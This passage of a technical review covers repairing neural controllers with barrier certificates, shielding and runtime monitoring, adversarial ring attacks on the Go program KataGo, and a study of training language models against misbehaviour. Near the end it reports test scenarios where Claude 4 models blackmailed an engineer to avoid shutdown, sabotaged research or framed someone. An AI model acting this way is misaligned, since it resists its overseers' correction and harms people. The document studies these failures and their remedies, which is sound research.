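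A different difficulty arises when a function must keep decreasing until the system reaches a single target state. The required decrease approaches zero near the target, so even slightly loose bounds can prevent a proof. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, train a controller with a Lyapunov function. They therefore use an SMT solver only outside a small ball around the target, and prove stability inside the ball with a linear approximation of the system. Mandal and colleagues avoid the problem because their goal is a square region, and the function doesn't have to decrease inside it.

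A proof in continuous time may also not apply to a controller that keeps each action fixed for a full time step. In quadrotor simulations with a verified neural barrier, *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) found that the barrier's value could fall faster during a step than the continuous condition allows. Five of 576 runs hit an obstacle, overlapping it by at most 6.6 cm. Adding a check of the next discrete state, with emergency braking as a backup, prevented all the collisions.

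Mandal and colleagues' proof has the opposite gap, since it covers the state at each control step but not the motion in between. This gap is small for the speed limit because, under constant thrust, the spacecraft's speed during a step rarely exceeds the higher of its speeds at the start and end, and the verifier checks both.

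## Repair after deployment: new obstacles and unknown dynamics

A barrier certificate proves safety only with respect to the unsafe set it was trained on. If a rockfall blocks part of a mine tunnel, for example, an inspection robot's certificate may still classify the blocked positions as safe, and its controller may steer the robot into the rocks. Training a new controller and certificate takes a long time, even though most of the state space hasn't changed.

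In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw a box around the new obstacle, keep the old controller and certificate outside the box, and look for a local controller and certificate inside it. The method needs a model of the dynamics and the location of the obstacle.

### Where the two certificates meet

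Inside the box, the local certificate B_new must meet the usual barrier conditions, with the obstacle as its unsafe set and the states in which runs enter the box as its start set. The method finds these entry states by reachability analysis. It then checks that the local certificate fits together with the old one, B, wherever a run crosses the edge of the box:

- α · (highest B_new just after entry) ≤ λ · (lowest B just before entry)
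- (highest B just after exit) ≤ α · λ′ · (lowest B_new just before exit)

Here λ and λ′ are the constants from the third barrier condition for B and B_new, and α is a positive number that rescales B_new. Suppose both constants are 0.5. If B can be as low as −2 just before entry and B_new is at most −0.5 just after it, α must be at least 2. If B_new can be as low as −0.8 just before exit and B is at most −1 just after it, α can be at most 2.5. Any α from 2 to 2.5 works. But if B could be as high as −0.6 just after exit, α could be at most 1.5, and no value would satisfy both conditions.

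The test is stricter than safety requires. B_new is already zero or negative wherever a run enters, so it would be enough for B to be zero or negative wherever a run leaves. In the last example, −0.6 meets this condition, so the system would be safe even though it fails the test.

### From a linear program to local retraining

The method tries three ways of finding the local certificate, starting with the fastest.

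1. **Linear program.** The controller stays fixed, and only the last layer of an existing certificate network changes. The other layers still compute the same features, after a linear map has stretched and shifted the new box onto the old one. The barrier conditions are then linear in the last layer's weights, much as output requirements were in Sotoudeh and Thakur's repairs. The program minimises the total violation over a grid of states, with margins large enough to cover the states in between. If the violation is zero, the certificate is valid.
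2. **Joint adjustment.** If some violation remains, it becomes a training loss for the local controller. After each update of the controller, the method solves the linear program again.
3. **Local retraining.** If joint adjustment runs out of time, the method trains a new controller and certificate for the box alone.

Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one at a time, to each of four benchmarks: B1, B2, mountain car and a pendulum. The first repair on each benchmark started from the original certificate, and each later repair started from the previously repaired one. All 20 repairs succeeded.

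| Task | First obstacle | Later obstacles | Local retraining alone | Full retraining, first obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 14–15 s | 195–271 s | 1,516 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 11–54 s | 197–249 s | 1,310 s |
| Mountain car | 322 s | 28–29 s | 173–239 s | 1,114 s |
| Pendulum | 932 s | 83–86 s | 635–715 s | over 7,200 s |

The median repair took 29 s. The linear program was enough for 15 of the 20 obstacles, but never for the first one. Joint adjustment solved three cases, and the first obstacles on mountain car and the pendulum needed local retraining.

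Full retraining succeeded only for the first obstacle on three of the tasks and exceeded the two-hour limit in the other 17 cases. In those three cases, local repair was 17.3 times faster on average, but only 3.5 times faster on mountain car. Raising the learning rate of full retraining tenfold or a hundredfold made every run fail. Because full retraining started from scratch, the experiment doesn't show how well it would do starting from the old controller.

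Local retraining also started from scratch, and it succeeded for all 20 obstacles. Most of the gain in reliability therefore seems to come from restricting the problem to a box, while reusing the old certificate mainly saves time.

After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original controller's. Some of this loss is probably unavoidable, since going around the obstacles may require a longer path.

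The starting certificate mattered on the harder tasks, mountain car and the pendulum. Both faster methods timed out on every obstacle when they started from the original certificate, but the linear program alone was enough when it started from any certificate already repaired for a box. The features of such a local certificate transfer better, perhaps because they already describe how to avoid an obstacle inside a box.

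### Choosing the size of the box

By default, the box extends beyond the obstacle on each side by twice the obstacle's width, so an obstacle between 2 and 3 on some axis gets a box from 0 to 5. Lv and colleagues varied this margin for the third obstacle on each task. The table gives the fastest method that worked and the time it took. Times for joint adjustment include any linear program that failed first. Times for local retraining cover only the retraining.

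| Margin | B1 | B2 | Mountain car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 × default | none | none | none | none |
| 0.8 × default | none | none | linear program, 8 s | linear program, 11 s |
| Default | linear program, 11 s | linear program, 9 s | linear program, 12 s | linear program, 15 s |
| 1.2 × default | linear program, 17 s | linear program, 13 s | joint adjustment, 95 s | joint adjustment, 160 s |
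| 1.4 × default | joint adjustment, 92 s | joint adjustment, 95 s | local retraining, 403 s | local retraining, 863 s |

A large box has more grid points, and a single last layer has to satisfy conditions over a wider range of states. If the box is too small, even local retraining fails. This is probably because some runs are already in the losing set when they enter the box, so no local controller can prevent them from failing.

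The default margin depends on the obstacle's width, but the necessary margin depends on how quickly the system can change course. The braking car from the earlier example needs 40 m to stop from a closing speed of 20 m/s. A stationary obstacle 1 m deep would get a box that begins only 2 m in front of it, far too late for the local controller to stop the car. The method would report a failure rather than produce a false proof. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a small box and enlarging it until the repair succeeds, but for a fast vehicle, the stopping distance would be a better initial margin.

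The proof for several obstacles also assumes that the boxes don't overlap and that no single step leads from one box into another. Obstacles close together have to share one larger box. The start set must lie outside every box, so the proof doesn't cover an obstacle that appears next to the vehicle. The vehicle needs to stop or use another safeguard until the repair is finished.

Each of the four benchmarks has only two physical state variables. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the linear program's speed on these tasks is weak evidence of its speed on larger systems.

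### Repairing once or overriding every time

Shielding could also keep the old controller away from a new obstacle. Lv and colleagues compared their method with the shield in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024). Older shields of this kind switch to a backup controller that ignores the task, which often slows progress. Banerjee and colleagues instead use a local planner to find safe recovery actions that also earn a high reward.

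The table shows the results with three obstacles over 200 runs. The repair time includes all three repairs, and the shielding time includes every safety check and override. Dividing the shielding time by 200 gives the average shielding time per run. The break-even point is the number of runs after which repair takes less total time than shielding.

| Task | Repair time | Shielding time | Break-even | Reward, repair | Reward, shielding | Successful runs, repair | Successful runs, shielding |
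|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 96 s | 573 s | 33 runs | 54.6 | 51.3 | 100% | 97% |
| B2 | 115 s | 159 s | 146 runs | 94.7 | 93.1 | 100% | 99% |
| Mountain car | 379 s | 1,010 s | 75 runs | 93.6 | 92.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | 1,102 s | 1,841 s | 120 runs | −175.9 | −199.5 | 100% | 100% |

Repair had lower total costs and higher rewards than shielding in every case, but its cost advantage depends on the number of runs. If an obstacle disappears after ten runs, shielding has the lower total cost on all four tasks. Lv and colleagues therefore recommend repair for lasting changes, such as those in mines, and shielding for temporary ones. A shield can also act immediately, while repair takes at least several seconds.

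The success rates are harder to interpret. Banerjee and colleagues designed their shield to be provably safe, but Lv and colleagues don't say whether the shield's failed runs ended in collisions or missed their goals.

### Learning from a safety controller's takeovers

Overrides become less frequent if the network learns from each one. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) pairs a neural controller with a simple backup whose safety has been established. The backup takes over when the network outputs an action that could lead to a state from which the backup can't guarantee safety. While the backup is in control, the method simulates what the network would have done, penalizes its dangerous actions and retrains it. The network regains control once the system is well away from danger.

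In one test, Phan and colleagues used a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 obstacles. They retrained the network during 10,000 runs, and the backup took over in 456 of them. They then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 start states. Runs with a dangerous action had fallen from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target had risen from 865 to 970. Continuing the original training for 3 million steps helped less than the 71,000 retraining updates, probably because those updates used states that the rover actually visited.

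*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) explicitly treats learning from takeovers as a repair problem. Its safety controller is a model predictive controller that checks whether a safe continuation exists after the network's action and replaces the action if there is none. The simplest repair trains the network to imitate the resulting runs until the safety controller no longer intervenes, but the network then also copies the safety controller's abrupt corrections.

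The second method therefore adjusts the safe runs before training on them, searching for runs that stay as close as possible to the old controller's behaviour without violating the specification. In a version of mountain car, the car must not exceed a set speed at the hilltop. The original network needed 83.8 steps on average but arrived too fast. Plain imitation met the speed limit in 89.3 steps, and training on the adjusted runs met it in 84.9.

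Zhou and colleagues also simulated a car that skids on an icy patch in a roundabout and has to return to its lane within 5 s. With the safety controller taking over, the car averaged 7.1 m/s and at one point slowed to 1.2 m/s. After repair with adjusted runs, it averaged 7.9 m/s, close to its target of 8 m/s, and never fell below 5.2 m/s. When the researchers removed the ice, the network trained by plain imitation still steered inwards at that spot and briefly left the lane, while the network trained on adjusted runs stayed in it.

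The repaired network is also fast enough to control the car, which needs a new action every 0.03 s. The network computes one in 0.0003 s, while the safety controller took 0.39 s on average to solve its optimisation problem.

Imitating the substitute actions doesn't always work. When Phan and colleagues trained pendulum controllers with the backup's actions in place of dangerous ones, the controllers still chose a dangerous action in all 1,000 test runs, while controllers trained with a penalty for their own dangerous actions never did. The results may differ from those of Zhou and colleagues because Phan and colleagues trained their networks from scratch by reinforcement learning, while Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned working networks by imitation. Neither method proves the retrained network safe, so a system that needs a guarantee must keep the safety controller.

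### Retraining without a model of the dynamics

A backup controller usually depends on a model of the system. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, assume they can run the system but don't know its equations of motion. They start with a trained controller and barrier certificate, monitor many runs, and retrain both networks on the states the monitor flags.

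A basic monitor would flag only unsafe states, after the faulty action has already been taken. Yu and colleagues' first monitor, CertPM, also flags states that break a barrier condition. To check the third condition without a model, it divides the change in the certificate's value from one observation to the next by the time elapsed. Another monitor, PredPM, estimates how soon the system could reach a violation if it accelerated towards one as hard as possible, so it can flag a state before anything has gone wrong.

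In their main test, Yu and colleagues simulated a delivery drone with eight state variables flying among 1,024 other drones. They monitored 1,000 runs for the repair and then measured the results over 50 new runs.

| States used for retraining | Number of states | Time outside the unsafe set | Time in the certified set | Time meeting the third condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before repair) | – | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
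| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% | – | – |
| Flagged by CertPM | 548 | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |
| Flagged by PredPM, widest setting | 1,000 | 99.09% | 100% | 91.67% |

CertPM cut the time in unsafe states from 6.01% to 0.87%, while the basic monitor cut it only to 3.39% and used more training states. Violations of the certificate therefore seem more informative than collisions alone. In a two-minute run, 0.87% is still about a second in unsafe states.

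The same figures show that the repaired certificate is wrong. It placed the drone in the certified set 100% of the time, including the 0.87% of the time the drone spent in unsafe states. A valid certificate would exclude every unsafe state from that set.

In a second test, a ship had to avoid 32 others on a river. Its controller was already safe almost all the time, so Yu and colleagues kept it fixed and retrained only the certificate. Violations became much rarer after two rounds totaling 35,000 monitored runs, but some remained.

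This method does not produce a proof because a barrier condition must hold in every state, and the monitor observes only the states that the runs visit. Without a model of the dynamics, a verifier can't bound what happens between those states. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that retraining could make a controller worse, although they never observed this. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

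With a model of the system, or at least a reliable bound on its motion, a monitor can prove safety for the next few moments. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, compute a region that contains every state the system could reach soon and verify the certificate only there. Suppose the monitor observes a vehicle every 0.1 s and the vehicle needs 1 s to stop. The monitor must check the next 1.2 s of motion, and each check must finish within 0.1 s. If a check fails, the vehicle still has time to stop.

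This takes much less computation than verifying the whole state space. With four variables, a grid with 100 points per variable has 100 million points, whereas covering a single run at the same spacing takes about 100. The region ahead of a vehicle is larger than a single run but still a small part of the state space. Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a satellite rendezvous task, where it detected faults in the certificate with little extra computation. A failed check triggers a warning or an emergency manoeuvre but doesn't correct the controller.

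## Go programs and language models: known failures and their causes

Without a proof, a repair removes only the failures that someone has found. Whether others remain depends partly on why the network failed.

Suppose the braking car from the earlier examples is closing at 20 m/s, and its controller starts to brake at a gap of 30 m instead of 40 m. A start state that leads to a collision is a failing input. Nearby speeds and gaps also lead to collisions, and together they form a region of similar failures. The cause is whatever made training produce this controller. Several causes could produce the same region:

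- **Missing training data:** few training runs had high closing speeds.
- **A wrong reward:** the penalty for a collision was too small compared with the reward for gentle driving.
- **A network that can't represent the right behaviour:** a single grid cell contains both states where the car must brake and states where it shouldn't.
- **An incomplete specification:** the requirement covered only the first second of each run, so later collisions did not count.

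If data were missing, other failures probably occur at high speeds. If the penalty was too small, the controller may take risks at any speed. In either case, a patch that makes the car brake at 40 m fixes the known region but does not fix any other failures with the same cause.

### When a proof makes the cause irrelevant

A complete proof would remove the need to know the cause. The argument has three premises:

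1. The specification includes everything that matters.
2. The model includes every way in which the real system can behave.
3. The proof covers every state or input that the system meets in use.

If all three premises are true, the system can't fail in any way that matters, whatever caused its earlier failures. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

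The specification for ReachECO's cruise controllers requires only that the cars never touch, so it would permit braking hard enough to injure the passengers. The same people often write the specification and choose the reward, so anything they forget in one is likely to be missing from the other. A controller with the resulting failure can then still be proven to meet the specification.

The second premise is doubtful when the model is itself learned, as in Wu and colleagues' quadrotor proofs. The third fails when a proof covers only a short time or a limited set of starting states. Bastani and colleagues' first cart-pole proof covered ten steps, and Lv and colleagues' repairs don't cover an obstacle that appears right next to the vehicle. A verifier can establish what a proof covers, but judging whether the specification and the model are adequate requires knowledge of the real system.

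When a proof's premise fails, it matters again how the controller came to behave safely. Suppose a patched controller has a proof for closing speeds up to 30 m/s, but its original training runs never exceeded 15 m/s. At 35 m/s, the proof no longer applies, and the controller still relies on what it learned in slow traffic. A controller retrained on fast traffic would probably do better at that speed, although nothing guarantees it.

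### Actions whose change would have prevented a failure

Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a narrower meaning of "cause". They adopt a definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In simplified form, a set of the controller's input-output pairs is an actual cause of a violation if:

- the controller had these outputs and the violation occurred,
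- different outputs for the same inputs would have prevented it, and
- no smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Their method needs a simulator but no access to the network's weights:

1. Divide the inputs and outputs into cells, and replace the controller with a table that gives one output for each input cell. Refine the cells until the table leads to the same outcome as the network.
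2. Simulate random tables until one meets the specification.
3. Move each changed entry back towards its original value, and keep each move if the run still succeeds.

Lu and colleagues tested this on a mountain car controller that failed to reach the hilltop within 110 steps from one start state. The table had 252 input cells and 20 possible outputs. The random search found three successful tables. After step 3, the first of these still differed from the original in 153 cells. They report these cells as the actual cause.

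That set can't be minimal. A run of 110 steps enters at most 110 cells, so at least 43 of the changes have no effect on the successful run. This is probably because step 3 goes through the cells only once. A change may be necessary when the method tests it but become unnecessary after it undoes later changes.

Even a minimal set would show only which actions to change, not why the network learned them, and a different random table could lead to a different set. The method also assumes an exact, deterministic model and a single start state, so a successful repair guarantees nothing about other start states. ReachECO's searches, by contrast, cover whole boxes of states.

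If the random search fails 3,838 times in a row, Lu and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of tables succeed. They infer from this that the cause probably lies outside the controller, for example in the environment. This inference is weak for difficult tasks, because good controllers may exist even if random tables almost never succeed, as with balancing a pole for 500 steps.

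### Go programs trained against known attacks

Go largely satisfies the first two premises, since the aim is to win and the rules are an exact model of the game. But there are far too many positions for a proof to cover, so developers have to rely on correcting the failures they find.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The amount of search before each move is measured in visits, and KataGo plays at a superhuman level from about 64 visits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, then surrounds and captures the ring. This cyclic attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although amateurs can beat the adversary.

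In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They trained new adversaries against each defended program. These adversaries could query the program's network but not see its weights.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
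| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | Cyclic, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The first defence came from KataGo's developers. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of training games from handwritten ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning, but new ones won with other kinds of ring. One adversary exploited a different mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, although a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. Training this "gift" attack took 6% of the computing power used to train the KataGo network it beat.

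The second defence is a counterexample-guided loop without a verifier. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. With at least 16 visits, the final program usually beat every earlier adversary. But the last adversary beat it in 42% of games even at 65,536 visits, and a separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the final program, won 81% of games at 512 visits.

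The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack had won 97% against the undefended program. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defences did. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* suggests that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might take too much computing power to be practical.

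Nearly all the successful attacks used rings of stones that look only slightly different to people. Someone who understands why one ring is in danger can defend against the others. KataGo's training corrected its play on much narrower sets of positions, and a ring of a different size or with different stones inside could still make it misjudge the position.

### Testing a suspected cause

One explanation was that KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and the rule might fail for a large ring of stones.

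For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. At 32,768 visits, the program played at about the level of top human professionals. An adversary fine-tuned against it still used rings to win 78% of games. Even the original adversary, trained only against a convolutional network, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits.

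The failure therefore doesn't require convolutions, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that always plays an equally strong opponent with the same blind spots may never learn that rings are dangerous.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues, complicates both explanations. They compared a convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks, starting 720 games for each from positions containing rings. The original adversary's success rate was 70.44% against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one, so architecture affects how often the failure occurs. Self-play isn't necessary for the failure, because both networks learned from a million human games instead. Dangerous rings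 are probably rare in both human and self-play games, which would make missing data a more likely common cause. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, so 23.91% may understate its weakness.

KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) announced experimental support for training transformers, and the first major transformer network followed that summer. AI Sensei, a website for analysing Go games, reports that the new network plays more strongly and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but gives no results against cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues' experiment is a reason to test the network against newly trained adversaries before assuming the problem is solved. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview with KataGo's creator, lists circular groups among the remaining weaknesses of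 Go programs.

### How far a repair carries over to other attacks

In image classification, researchers can measure how well a repair transfers by testing it on attacks other than the one it was made for. *DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) compares the activity of neurons on ordinary images with their activity on images altered to mislead the network. At run time, it moves the outputs of selected neurons towards their typical values on ordinary images, or sets them to zero, without changing the weights.

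The table shows the accuracy of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Each row is a repair based on one attack method, and each column is a test.

| Repair based on | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | APGD-DLR | Square | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 5.9% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 40.6% | 38.4% | 97.7% |
| FGSM | 73.1% | 73.8% | 80.2% | 50.3% | 40.5% | 97.1% |
| SPSA | 71.2% | 72.5% | 87.5% | 25.2% | 27.6% | 95.9% |
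| APGD-DLR | 9.2% | 6.2% | 9.7% | 62.8% | 56.7% | 97.5% |
| Square | 9.0% | 5.9% | 10.5% | 61.7% | 58.3% | 97.6% |

The attacks fall into two groups. A repair based on FGSM works equally well against PGD and SPSA but hardly helps against Square. A repair based on APGD-DLR helps against Square, and vice versa, but both repairs barely improve accuracy on the other three attacks. The two groups may exploit different weaknesses in the network.

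A repair can also make the network more vulnerable to other attacks. The repair based on SPSA lowered accuracy under APGD-DLR from 40.6% to 25.2%, which a test using only FGSM, PGD and SPSA would have missed. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two percentage points in every row, so checking it would have given little sign of the problem.

### Language models trained on the test or on the reasons

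*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compared correcting known failures in Claude, Anthropic's language model, with addressing their suspected cause. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for such behaviour. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, other training might have encouraged it, or safety training might have left gaps where the model reverted to patterns from its initial training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

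They favour the last explanation. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, while the tests asked the model to act on its own using tools. Misbehaviour was also much more frequent when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. They also cite improved behaviour during later reinforcement learning, but those runs used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so the improvement is weak evidence that training for other abilities did not contribute.

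Kutasov and colleagues tried to correct the known failures directly by generating scenarios similar to the tests and training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses that avoided the harmful action. They also trained it on a dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
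| Similar scenarios, correct actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice data achieved the same result as training on the largest set of similar scenarios, with about 1/28 of the text. It also produced the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a separate automated audit. Training on similar scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved far more often than later models that had not trained on those scenarios.

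Another experiment used documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs to teach principles. The documents and stories did not depict the test scenarios, but training on them reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

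These results support training on reasons, but the comparison with the advice data is confounded. Claude rewrote each response in the last step of making that data, so that it fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below the original 22%. The quality of the responses may therefore matter more than the choice of users' dilemmas as the topic. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

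Training on the test scenarios also makes a low failure rate on them weak evidence of behaviour elsewhere. The same applies to controllers such as the underwater vehicle's, which ISAR repaired and tested on the same samples.

### When to patch anyway

A patch is often still the right response. It can be ready in seconds, and a verifier can check that it corrects one region and leaves the rest alone. A claim about the cause is harder to check because it concerns failures that nobody has seen yet, and it may be wrong. For example, replacing KataGo's convolutional network with Tseng and colleagues' transformer to fix the ring problem would have taken 563 GPU-days of training, and the new program would still lose to rings.

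Fixing the cause of a failure usually means retraining, which can change behaviour in regions where the network never failed. Patches avoid most of that risk. KataGo has an optional feature, introduced in October 2025, that works like a temporary patch. If a user explores a line of play and the search discovers a good move it had overlooked, the program stores that result without changing the network, and is more likely to find the move when the user returns to an earlier position.

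Remaining failures matter more if someone is looking for them. When wind or traffic triggers the failures, patching the most frequent ones lowers the accident rate even if their underlying cause remains. But an attacker can find one remaining weakness and use it in every game, as the adversaries did with KataGo. Even without an attacker, failures too rare to affect the return can be unacceptable if a single one is fatal.

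Engineers can patch the known failures immediately and investigate the cause separately. To test a suspected cause, they can hold back some failures from the repair, preferably ones that look different from the rest. For example, engineers may suspect that a cruise controller causes collisions because its training data lacks fast traffic. If they are right, adding fast traffic should also prevent held-back collisions at speeds and gaps that the new data doesn't include. If those collisions still occur, the suspected cause is wrong or incomplete, and the retraining has only patched the failures it covered.
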